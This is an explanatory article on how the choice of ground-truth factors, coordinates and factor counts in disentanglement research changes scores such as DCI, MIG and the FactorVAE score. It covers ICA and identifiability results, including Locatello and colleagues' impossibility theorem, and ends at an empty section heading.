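# Observer dependence of ground-truth factors in disentanglement research

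## What disentanglement means and where the factors come from

Disentanglement research is a branch of machine learning that trains models to describe data, usually images, with a small set of internal variables. Each variable tracks one property of the thing shown, such as an object's horizontal position, size or colour. Researchers call these properties factors of variation. To check whether a model has succeeded, they need a list of the factors it should have found, but the same data can usually be described by more than one such list.

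A square image, 64 pixels on a side, shows an orange ellipse on a black background. One description puts the centre of the ellipse 30 pixels to the right of the lower left corner and 40 pixels above it, and gives the colour as full red, half green and no blue. Another puts the centre 50 pixels from that corner, at an angle of about 53 degrees, and gives the colour as a hue of 30 degrees at full saturation and full brightness. Both describe shape, size and tilt in the same way. A graphics program could redraw the image from either description, and simple formulas convert one into the other. Each description uses its own factor set, meaning one complete choice of coordinates for the data, and the conversion between them is a reparametrisation. The descriptions differ only in what counts as changing one factor. If the ellipse moves to the right, one number changes in the first description and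 two change in the second. If it moves straight away from the corner, two numbers change in the first and one changes in the second.

### Factors, images and latents

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-step process that most of the field assumes produces the data. Some process first draws values for a few factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), from a probability distribution. A generator then turns those values into an observation x, such as an image. The model is meant to reverse this process. Its encoder takes x and returns a list of numbers r(x), each of which is called a latent. No formal definition of disentanglement is generally accepted, but the common intuition is that a change in a single factor should change a single latent.

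An encoder that returned the ellipse's two Cartesian coordinates would pass this test against the first description and fail it against the second, even though the encoder and the images were the same in both cases.

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) states the requirement in the opposite direction, saying that each latent should be sensitive to one factor and relatively insensitive to the rest. The two wordings usually agree, but they differ when a model uses two latents for one factor, such as one for reds and yellows and another for the remaining hues. Each latent then depends only on hue, but a large change in hue changes both.

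The model behind much of this work is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder returns a small bell curve for each latent, with a mean and a width, instead of a single number. During training the procedure draws a random value from each curve, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from those noisy values. Training then maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

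Here q(z | x) is the encoder's bell curves, p(x | z) is the probability the decoder gives the original image, and p(z) is a fixed standard bell curve in every latent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term, averaged over the random draws, rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the encoder for departing from the standard curve, which it must do whenever a latent carries information about the image. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE by setting β above 1, which strengthens this penalty and so limits how much information the latents can carry. They hypothesized that a model under this pressure would settle on the most efficient code, and that if independent factors had produced the data, this code would line up with them. The reconstructions lose fine detail as a result of the stronger penalty.

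Neither term of the formula refers to position, hue or any other factor. Under the standard protocol, which *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still follows, researchers train models on unlabeled images and use the factors only afterwards, to compute a disentanglement score. Any match between latents and factors must therefore come from something other than the formula or labels. Locatello and colleagues proved that the data alone cannot produce this match without assumptions about both the model and the data.

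### Who picks the factors

*Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) that much of the later work cites, sets out the goal of disentanglement. They argued that an artificial intelligence must learn to identify and separate the "underlying explanatory factors" behind the raw data from its sensors. Their example is a photograph in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact. They expect such factors to tend to vary independently, with only a few changing from one moment to the next. But they do not say who or what decides which factors are explanatory. One of their expectations concerns concepts "useful for describing the world around us", but they do not specify who is describing the world or for what purpose.

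In practice, most researchers have avoided the question of where the factors come from. According to *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), most approaches, including its own, assume that researchers know the target factors in advance. Researchers can know these factors because someone used them to build the dataset.

The two best-known cases are *dSprites*, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) call a unit test for disentanglement, and *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018). Each team chose a handful of variables, gave each one a range and a number of steps, and had a program render every combination exactly once.

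| Property | dSprites | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 values: square, ellipse, heart | 4 values |
| Scale | 6 values | 8 values |
| Orientation | 40 values over a full turn | 15 values from −30 to 30 degrees |
| Position | 32 horizontal × 32 vertical values | fixed |
| Colour | white only | 10 hues each for floor, wall and object |
| Total images | 737,280 | 480,000 |

Each dataset file stores every image with the values that produced it. These values are the ground-truth factors against which researchers score models. Researchers still use both datasets. *From Core to Detail* (2026), for example, reports results on both.

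Datasets can use the same name for different factors. According to the *Supplementary Material for Lost in Latent Space*, "orientation" in dSprites means the rotation of the shape about its own centre, while in 3D Shapes it means the angle from which the viewer sees the scene, and the objects themselves never turn. Rendering every combination of factor values once also makes the factors statistically independent, so the designer imposes this independence rather than discovering it in the images.

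### Coordinates, grain and range

A designer who lists factors makes several decisions at once, and these decisions raise different problems.

Datasets can use different coordinates for the same property. 3D Shapes describes colour by hue. Color-dSprites, a coloured variant of dSprites, divides each of the red, green and blue channels into 8 levels, as *IB-GAN* (2025) describes. In 2019 Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues presented MPI3D, a dataset of more than a million photographs of objects on a robotic arm, in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. Its colour factor is one of six named paints: red, green, blue, white, olive and brown. Position in dSprites is a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, whereas in MPI3D it is a pair of joint angles. One is for rotation about a vertical axis at the arm's base and the other for rotation about a horizontal axis, and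 each covers 180 degrees in 40 steps.

A model can sometimes recover how many coordinates there are without recovering which ones. *From Core to Detail* trains a model that ranks its latents by how much information they carry. In all four reported runs on dSprites, which has five varying factors, the information dropped sharply after the fifth latent. This is a real finding about the images, but it does not favour the designer's coordinates, because relabelling position with distance and angle instead of x and y would still give five factors.

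Designers must also choose how finely to divide properties into factors. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) consider images of a single object that varies in appearance and position. They treat it as plausible that the images come from a process with three factors (shape, colour, position) or one with five (shape, hue, saturation, horizontal position, vertical position).

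Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give an example where the finer list contains redundant entries. Instruments on a circuit with a resistor can measure four quantities: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws relate them: R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR, where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a constant of the material. Given T and I, the first law yields R and the second then yields V, so the four factors have only two degrees of freedom. A model that tracks voltage is correct, and so is one that keeps only T and I. Joshi and colleagues conclude that both levels of description are valid and that the representation alone cannot show which is appropriate.

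Finally, the designer chooses each factor's range and how densely to sample it. Matthey and colleagues aimed for the smallest steps at which all images would still differ in their pixels. But a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so several angles produce the same image and no encoder could tell the angles apart.

Later papers fixed this in different ways. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) kept only orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which cut the dataset to 184,320 images. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) kept the images and changed the labels, so that squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees share one orientation value. *DSReg* (2026) also restricts the range to a quarter turn, because otherwise the assumption behind its test fails for every method. This restriction discards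 distinguishable orientations of the heart, which lacks the square's rotational symmetry. As a result of these changes, "the orientation factor of dSprites" can now refer to at least three different variables.

The choice of range also determines whether a factor has ends. Hue values near 0 and near 1 are almost the same red, but as labels on a line they are at opposite ends. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) trained a model that arranges sample images along a row of 40 sites. The two reds landed 39 steps apart when the row was open, and one step apart when the researchers joined it into a ring. The researchers had to supply the ring themselves. In their own dataset, FactoShapes, they also set object scale to run from 0.75 to 1.5 and limited position so that the largest object stays within the frame.

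### Facts, conventions or tasks

Researchers disagree about whether these choices reflect facts about the world. One camp thinks they do, so a model can get the factors right or wrong. In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues assume that images come from a "true world simulator" fed with ground-truth factors. Gondal and colleagues describe factors as causes of the image that do not cause one another, so each can change without affecting the rest. A year after β-VAE, in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the field had little agreement on what the generative factors are. They still assumed that the structure of the world determines a natural way to divide it up. For an object that moves around a grid and changes colour, separating position from colour is natural, and a division that mixes the two is possible but unnatural.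 Their realism is limited, because they think the world's structure determines which factors are separate but mostly not which coordinates describe them. They allow any rotation of the position axes, and either hue or RGB for colour.

Others regard the factors as conventions. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, call the ground-truth factors of standard benchmarks "subjective". A researcher may encode colour as RGB, as hue with saturation and brightness, or as a set of categories, and may split or merge factors. Michlo and colleagues complain that the literature largely ignores this freedom. Duan and colleagues make a similar point, considering the competing colour systems equally valid.

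The program that rendered a synthetic dataset did take x and y as its inputs, as a realist can point out. But a program that took distance and angle could have produced the same image files, so this is only a fact about how the files were made. To favour x and y for any other reason, the realist has to find that reason in the images or in the physical process behind them. MPI3D provides more support of this kind than dSprites, because its two joint angles correspond to two joints that the experimenters could move separately. Ordinary photographs have no list of inputs to consult.

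A third position is that the factors depend on the task. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) gives the example of a collection of fruit images. If the task is to describe the fruit, its type, colour and size are factors, while the background colour and the shadows are nuisances. Someone studying the lighting would presumably do the reverse. Joshi and colleagues make the same argument about the circuit, where the right number of quantities, two or four, depends on the downstream task.

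A general-purpose representation has to be built before anyone knows what it will be used for. Bengio and colleagues had already noted that it is often hard to say beforehand which variations will matter, and that one set of features may serve several tasks with different needs. They advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. This is sensible advice about which properties to keep, but it doesn't help with choosing coordinates, because both descriptions of the orange ellipse keep all the information.

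## How the choice of factors changes a disentanglement score

Disentanglement scores replace the pass or fail of the ellipse example with a number, usually between 0 and 1. Computing the score requires both the latents and a table of factor values, so using a different table can change the score from 1 to 0 even when the model and the images stay the same.

### Two common scores

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which later papers call DCI. The evaluator trains a second, simpler model, the probe, to predict each of the dataset's K factors from all L of the model's latents. The trained probe yields an L × K importance matrix R, whose nonnegative entry R_ij measures how much latent i contributes to predicting factor j.

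To find out whether latent i tracks one factor or several, the evaluator divides its row by the row's total:

P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + … + R_iK).

The entries of the new row add up to 1, like probabilities. The latent's score is one minus the entropy of that row, with logarithms to base K:

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

Entropy measures how evenly importance is spread across the row. If it all falls on one factor, the entropy is 0 and D_i is 1. If all K factors share it equally, the entropy is 1 and D_i is 0. The overall disentanglement score is the weighted average D = Σ_i ρ_i D_i, where ρ_i is latent i's share of all the importance in R, so a latent that predicts nothing hardly counts. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, with logarithms to base L, and is 1 when each factor depends on a single latent. Informativeness is based on the probe's prediction error.

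Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score that needs no probe, the mutual information gap or MIG. The mutual information I(c; v) is the number of bits by which knowing latent c reduces uncertainty about factor v. The entropy H(v) is the whole of that uncertainty, for example 5 bits for 32 equally likely positions. For each factor v_j, let c_a be the latent that carries the most information about it and c_b the runner-up. Then

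MIG = (1/K) Σ_j [I(c_a; v_j) − I(c_b; v_j)] / H(v_j).

A factor contributes 1 to the sum if one latent determines it and no other latent carries information about it, and 0 if the two most informative latents carry equal information about it.

Kim and Mnih introduced a third score in 2018 with a model called FactorVAE. To compute it, the evaluator fixes one factor, draws a batch of images in which the others vary, and notes which latent varies least relative to its usual spread. After many batches, a majority vote assigns each latent to a factor, and the score is the accuracy of that assignment on new batches. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* reports this score together with DCI disentanglement.

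### Turning the axes

Suppose a model's two latents equal x and y exactly, and that x and y are independent and vary equally. The designer, however, has labelled position along axes turned by an angle θ:

u = x cos θ + y sin θ
v = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

A linear probe recovers u and v without error, and its coefficients are the sines and cosines in these formulas. The squared coefficients can serve as importances because here they equal the share of each factor's variance that each latent accounts for. The row of R for latent x is (cos²θ, sin²θ), and the row for latent y is (sin²θ, cos²θ). At 10 degrees each row contains 0.97 and 0.03, which gives an entropy of 0.20 and a score of 0.80. At 30 degrees the entries are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.19. At 45 degrees the entries are equal and the score is 0. The score rises back to 1 at 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the axes and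 reverses one of them.

Other ways of measuring importance give other values between the same endpoints. Eastwood and Williams used the absolute size of the coefficients from a lasso regression, a linear probe with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Without the effect of that penalty, absolute coefficients give much lower scores at 10 and 30 degrees. For the FactorVAE score, when u is fixed, x can vary only through v sin θ and y only through v cos θ, so x varies less than y at every angle below 45 degrees. With large batches, the vote is therefore always right until the two latents tie at 45 degrees.

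| Angle between latents and factors | DCI disentanglement, squared coefficients | DCI disentanglement, absolute coefficients | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (chance) |

The score also depends on how many factors are listed, because that number is the base of the logarithm. Suppose the dataset has five factors, as dSprites does, and the model tracks the three factors other than position perfectly. A latent that is equally important for two of the five factors has D_i = 1 − log₅2 = 0.57, compared with 0 when there are only two factors. Turning the position axes by 45 degrees then lowers overall DCI disentanglement only from 1 to 0.83. MIG drops to 0.6 if x and y have the same distribution, since both position factors contribute 0.

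Researchers disagree about whether a score should change when the representation is rotated. Chen and colleagues wanted it to, because they regard unaligned latents as a sign of entanglement. They criticized the score in the original β-VAE paper for failing to detect alignment. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *Measuring Disentanglement*. They argue that a perfectly disentangled representation still keeps the factors independent after it is rotated, so a good scoring method should find the right axes before computing the score.

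Eastwood and Williams had already conceded part of this point. If the factors have a spherically symmetric distribution and affect the data only through linear combinations, a model can recover them only up to a rotation. In that case, they wrote, informativeness remains valid but disentanglement and completeness do not. They still declined to rotate the latents into line with the factors before scoring, because they wanted to evaluate models that will have no access to the factors in use. That requirement is reasonable for a model somebody wants to use as it stands, but it does not determine which axes the evaluator should use as the factors.

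### Distance and angle

Polar coordinates produce an equally sharp reversal. Let the positions be spread uniformly over a disc, and let one latent equal the distance from the centre. Knowing the distance narrows down x, because a point near the centre cannot have a large x. The latent carries exactly 1 bit of information about x and, by symmetry, 1 bit about y. With mutual information as the importance measure, its row against (x, y) is therefore (1, 1), which normalises to (½, ½) and scores 0. Against (distance, angle), the same latent scores 1, because it determines the distance and carries no information about the angle, which is independent of distance on a uniform disc.

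Adding a second latent for the angle does not raise the score when the factors are x and y. The angle carries about 2.2 bits about each, so its row is also split evenly between them. The encoder therefore has a DCI disentanglement of 0, even though the two latents together determine the position exactly.

This encoder's MIG is above zero because MIG compares latents for each factor, whereas DCI disentanglement compares factors for each latent. The angle shares roughly 1.2 more bits of mutual information with x than the distance does, and likewise with y. MIG divides this gap by the factor's entropy. If the designer divides each axis into 32 equally likely steps, as in dSprites, the entropy is 5 bits and MIG is roughly a quarter.

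With a linear probe, the polar encoder can get a perfect DCI disentanglement score of 1 against Cartesian factors. Distance has no linear relation to x or y. An angle that runs from 0 to 360 degrees, starting at the x axis, has a linear relation to y but none to x. In a large sample, the angle's importance for y is therefore the only importance left in the matrix, which gives the score of 1. If the angle starts at the diagonal instead, x and y share the importance equally and the score is 0. Informativeness would reveal the problem, since in the first case the probe explains about half the variance of y and none of the variance of x, but readers would not see this in a paper that reports only the disentanglement component.

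The disc is an idealised case. Experiments with trained models, which a later section describes, show how much scores move in practice.

### One factor or two

A designer can also keep the coordinates and change how many factors they form. Suppose a model has three latents, equal to x, y and the object's size, all independent. One designer lists three factors: x, y and size. Another lists two: position, with one value for each point of a 32 by 32 grid, and size. (The example needs a second factor because logarithms to base 1 do not exist.)

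Under the second list, the x and y latents are each useful only for position, so every row of the importance matrix still has a single nonzero entry and DCI disentanglement stays at 1. But the position column is now split equally between two of the three latents, so its completeness is 1 − log₃2 ≈ 0.37. Averaging this with the perfect score for size gives an overall completeness of 0.68. MIG falls further, because the x and y latents each carry 5 of the 10 bits in position, so they tie and position contributes nothing to the score.

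A model could instead have only two latents, one for size and one that numbers the 1,024 grid points row by row. This model matches the second designer's list. When it is scored against the first list, DCI disentanglement falls to 0.58 because the numbering latent encodes both x and y. Completeness and MIG stay at 1 because only one latent carries information about each factor.

| Latents | Factor set | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MIG |
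|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, size | x, y, size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x, y, size | position, size | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| grid number, size | position, size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| grid number, size | x, y, size | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |

Merging factors can lower completeness and MIG for a model that encodes them separately, and splitting factors can lower disentanglement for a model that combines them. Carbonneau and colleagues tested the first effect with constructed latents. Completeness from a random forest probe (an average of many decision trees) was 0.7 when two latents encoded each factor and 0.4 when four did. MIG was 0 in both cases because it compares only the two best latents. The lasso probe gave a completeness of 1 in both cases because its penalty discards duplicate latents.

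Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that disentanglement matters more than completeness in practice. Completeness makes sense only if the designer has broken every property down into one-dimensional factors, and perhaps nobody knows how to do that for properties such as lighting or a speaker's voice. Following their advice makes an evaluation less sensitive to merging factors, but splitting a factor or changing the axes can still lower the disentanglement score.

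A designer can also leave a factor out. Chen and colleagues scored models on dSprites against scale, rotation and the two position coordinates, and treated shape as noise. A model that tracks those four factors perfectly and carries no information about shape has a MIG of 1 on their list and 0.8 on the full list of five. Its DCI disentanglement can stay at 1 on both lists. Joshi and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and independent factors, a factor the model ignores adds nothing to DCI's importance matrix and so does not affect the average.

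### Changes that leave a score alone

Reparametrising the factors by reordering them, reversing the direction of one, or changing its units does not affect any score described so far.

Stretching a factor unevenly is a harder case. A designer might record the area of a square instead of its side length, which changes the spacing of the values but not their order. In theory this does not affect MIG, because mutual information stays the same when the values of a factor are relabeled one for one. In practice, evaluators usually estimate mutual information by sorting continuous values into bins. Carbonneau and colleagues gave each factor its own latent but stretched the relation between them into an increasingly steep curve. Bins of equal width then put most of the data in the middle, and MIG fell even though the match was still perfect. DCI with a random forest stayed high, since the trees can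 follow any curve.

Scores based on linear fits are more sensitive to the choice of factors. The SAP score resembles MIG but uses the share of a factor's variance that a linear fit on one latent explains. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) set each of two latents to the fifteenth power of a different factor, with both factors uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each latent completely determines its factor, but the SAP score was 0.32.

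Combining factors with one another changes DCI disentanglement and MIG the most, and even a partial combination can have this effect. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that a set of rectangles can be described by length and width, or by diagonal and width. A model with latents for length and width does well on the first factor set. On the second, its width latent scores lower because it helps predict both factors, while its length latent still helps predict only the diagonal. In response, they take the first factor set as given and state that they measure disentanglement relative to it.

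A score can also be unaffected by rotations. Joshi and colleagues sort scores by the changes that leave each one unchanged. The plain R² of a linear probe (the share of the factors' variance it explains) is the same whether the latents match the factors perfectly or are any invertible linear mixture of them. An evaluator who uses it doesn't have to choose axes, but can't tell from the score whether separate latents track separate factors.

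Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) considered in *DCI-ES* the case where there are as many latents as factors, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1. With a suitable nonlinear probe and importance measure, each latent is then an invertible function of one factor. With a linear probe, the normalised latents match the normalised factors up to order and sign. Perfect scores from a nonlinear probe therefore rule out a latent that mixes size and position, but they don't determine whether size means area or side length.

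### When the new factors depend on each other

Changing the factor set can also change whether the factors are independent. In dSprites, x and y are independent, but distance and angle measured from the lower left corner of the square of positions are dependent, because the distance can reach one side length along an edge and 1.41 side lengths along the diagonal. Axes turned by 45 degrees also give dependent coordinates, because an extreme value of one allows only one value of the other. If positions are instead uniform over a disc, distance and angle from the center are independent, while x and y share about 0.2 bits of information.

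Carbonneau and colleagues note that every score in their review assumes independent factors. When the factors are dependent, a perfect encoder can score below the maximum. On the disc, with 32 steps per axis, latents exactly equal to x and y have a MIG of about 0.96 against (x, y), because latent x carries a little information about y. This loss is small, but stronger dependence causes a larger one. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* describes a test in which the latents matched four factors one for one. When the factors became strongly dependent, MIG, SAP and the FactorVAE score all fell below their maximum.

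Dependence between factors barely changed DCI disentanglement scores in that test, probably because DCI's probe uses all the latents at once. If latent y already predicts factor y well, latent x adds little to the prediction, however closely x and y are related. By contrast, MIG examines each latent alone and counts all the information it carries, including what it shares with other factors. DCI with a nonlinear probe does give a perfect encoder a score below 1 when one factor is an exact function of another, as Joshi and colleagues proved, because either latent can then predict either factor. This happens, for example, when a designer lists position on both a linear and a logarithmic scale.

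Dependence between factors can also raise a score. Joshi and colleagues found that 25 of 62 papers on two neighbouring topics, causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, used the mean correlation coefficient. This metric pairs each latent with one factor and averages the strength of the correlations. Suppose one latent is the first factor plus half the second, and the other is the second plus half the first. By Joshi and colleagues' formula, the coefficient is 0.89 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the latents mix the factors in the same way in both cases.

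A model's score can differ between factor sets for two reasons. If it scores 0.9 against (x, y) and 0.6 against (distance, angle), its latents may line up better with the first set, or the second set may have a lower maximum score because its factors overlap. *SimVAE* (2019) helps separate the two by reporting the MIG of the true factors scored against themselves, which is the score a perfect encoder would reach on that data.

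## Why the data alone do not fix the factors

Statistical independence cannot identify a single set of factors if curved coordinates are allowed, because infinitely many sets are then independent. If curved coordinates are excluded, it does identify one pair of axes in some simple cases. The factors of dSprites and 3D Shapes are independent by design, and Bengio and colleagues expected something similar of natural data. This suggests looking for the right factors without consulting a designer, by trying different coordinates for the data and keeping those that are independent. Some training methods rely on this idea. FactorVAE, for instance, penalizes dependence between latents.

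### When independence fixes the axes

Suppose positions are spread uniformly over a square, with x and y each running from −1 to 1. These coordinates are independent, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives coordinates u and v that share about 0.44 bits of information, so someone who requires independent factors would prefer x and y. The two coordinates are uncorrelated whatever the angle of rotation, so a check for correlation alone would not single out x and y.

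Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that uses this difference. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. It can first transform the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only a rotation to find.

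A theorem that Georges Darmois published in 1953, restated in lecture slides by Jutten (2024), explains why there is only one answer. If two weighted sums of independent sources are themselves independent, any source that appears in both sums must be Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve. With two sources, every rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees puts both sources into both sums, so the rotated pair can be independent only if both sources are Gaussian. If at most one source is Gaussian, only the original axes give independent values. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives the same condition for any number of sources. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain undetermined, but disentanglement scores generally ignore them.

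ICA can find the axes by looking for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, since a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. One measure of this is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. For positions on the square, measured along a direction at angle θ to the x axis, it is −1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1.2 along the axis, −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees. Kurtosis is farthest from 0 along the designer's axes, so ICA can find them without labels.

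This result does support the idea that data can select factors, but only in a narrow setting. ICA in this form considers only weighted sums as candidate factors, which excludes distance and angle. It also assumes that the observations are weighted sums of the factors, but the pixels of an image are not weighted sums of an object's coordinates.

### The Gaussian plane

Now let x and y be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

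p(x, y) = (1/2π) exp(−(x² + y²)/2).

This is a function of x times a function of y, which is what independence means. Turning the axes leaves the squared distance from the centre unchanged, so u² + v² = x² + y², and the density has the same form in u and v. Every rotated pair is therefore independent too. In polar coordinates, with distance r and angle φ, the density becomes

p(r, φ) = r exp(−r²/2) · (1/2π),

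where the extra r appears because a ring farther from the centre has more area. This is again a product, with one part for the distance and a constant for the angle, so distance and angle are independent as well.

| Distribution of positions | x and y | Axes turned by 45° | Distance and angle from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a square | independent | dependent | dependent |
| Uniform on a disc | dependent | dependent | independent |
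| Gaussian with equal variances | independent | independent | independent |

Requiring the factors to be independent rules out some of these candidates on the square and the disc, but none on the Gaussian plane. Hyvärinen and Oja note that the Gaussian density is completely symmetric, so it contains no information about the directions of the original axes.

Statisticians have known about the rotation problem for decades from factor analysis, a method that explains many measurements by a few hidden Gaussian variables. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely. Two recordings give three numbers (two variances and one covariance), but the matrix that mixes two sources has four entries. The missing number is the angle of rotation. With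 ten sources, there are 55 variances and covariances for 100 entries, which leaves 45 angles undetermined.

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that VAEs have the same problem because they usually assume Gaussian latents. If we rotate the latents and adjust the decoder to compensate, the model generates exactly the same distribution of images.

### Bending the square

Avoiding Gaussians is not enough to secure the factors, even though a rigid rotation of the square did not keep its coordinates independent. Ehsandoust, Babaie-Zadeh and colleagues (2017) give a counterexample in *Blind Source Separation in Nonlinear Mixtures*. They rotate each point of the square about the centre by an angle that shrinks with distance and reaches zero at distance 1. If the angle falls steadily from 90 degrees at the centre, the point (0.5, 0) turns by 45 degrees and lands at about (0.35, 0.35), while points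 beyond distance 1 stay where they are. Each thin ring turns as a whole, so the points remain uniformly spread, and the outline of the square does not change. The two new coordinates are therefore independent, although inside the disc each of them mixes x and y.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such alternatives exist for any independent factors with a probability density. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the factors, with d at least 2. There are then infinitely many invertible functions f such that

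- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, so that changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones;
- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so that the new factors are also independent and take the same values equally often.

To construct f, the proof first replaces each factor value with its percentile, the share of the distribution at or below that value. These percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The proof then replaces each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. The factors are now independent Gaussians, and they remain independent when multiplied by an orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects them. Finally, the proof reverses the first two steps, converting the Gaussian values to percentiles and the percentiles to values on the original scales.

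Suppose an ellipse can appear anywhere in a square 40 pixels wide, and A is a rotation of the axes by 45 degrees. The table shows the construction applied to two images. In the second, the ellipse is 16 pixels farther to the right.

| Step | Ellipse at (20, 20) | Ellipse at (36, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.50 |
| Gaussian values | 0, 0 | 1.28, 0 |
| After the rotation | 0, 0 | 0.91, −0.91 |
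| Percentiles again | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| New factors | 20, 20 | 32.7, 7.3 |

A purely horizontal movement changes both new factors, but across the whole dataset they are uniform between 0 and 40 and independent of each other, just like x and y.

Only the rotation mixes the factors, since every other step acts on one factor at a time. By the chain rule, the derivative of new factor i with respect to old factor j is the entry A_ij of the rotation matrix multiplied by the derivatives of the other steps, which are nonzero almost everywhere. If the matrix has no zeros, every new factor therefore depends on every old one. Infinitely many rotation matrices have no zeros, including, in two dimensions, every rotation by an angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees.

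If a generator G turns the old factors z into images, a second generator can produce images from the new factors w = f(z) by inverting f and then applying G. Because w has the same distribution as z, both generators produce the same images with the same frequencies. A training procedure that receives only images therefore gets the same input in both cases. An encoder that recovers z perfectly is fully entangled with respect to w, so no method can disentangle both sets of factors.

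The theorem requires continuous factors, so it does not cover dSprites, which has a finite number of factor combinations. But each combination occurs once in dSprites, so any reshuffling of the 737,280 labels among the images leaves the factors independent. Most reshufflings would give neighbouring images very different labels, but the theorem's construction shows that alternatives can also be smooth. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

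### The older result

Twenty years earlier, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, had shown that there are always infinitely many solutions if the function that mixes the sources is unrestricted. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) credits them with the rotated-Gaussian counterexample as well. It also explains that avoiding Gaussian sources no longer helps, because a function applied to one source at a time can give that source any distribution, including a Gaussian.

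Part of the argument goes back further, to 1952, when Darmois gave a recipe for turning any two variables into independent ones. The recipe keeps the first variable and replaces the second with its percentile among the cases that share the same value of the first. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 1999 result as a slight generalisation of this recipe and the 2019 theorem as a slight variation. Locatello and colleagues say that their result will not surprise readers who know ICA. They see its novelty in the explicit construction of factor sets that are completely entangled with each other.

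With Darmois's recipe, an adjusted version of polar coordinates passes the independence test even on a square. Let positions be uniform on a square of side 1, and measure distance and angle from the lower left corner. At distances up to 1, the angle ranges over the full 90 degrees, but at distance 1.2, only angles between about 33.6 and 56.4 degrees stay inside the square, so distance and angle are dependent. The recipe replaces the angle with its percentile among positions at the same distance, which is uniformly distributed at every distance. An angle of 50 degrees, for example, is at the 56th percentile near the corner and at the 72nd at distance 1.2. Distance and this percentile are independent, as x and y are, and together they still determine the position. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the general situation absurd, because on independence alone any observed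 variable could count as one of the independent components. For images, even the brightness of a single pixel would qualify if it varied continuously.

All of these results assume that the observations are separate, unordered draws and that the generator may be any smooth invertible function. Time series and restrictions on the generator can restore identifiability, meaning that the data and stated assumptions together determine the factors up to harmless changes such as reordering. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning needs inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The model needs these biases for training to arrive at one particular set of factors, and the dataset must suit them for that set to be the intended one.

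### Twelve thousand models

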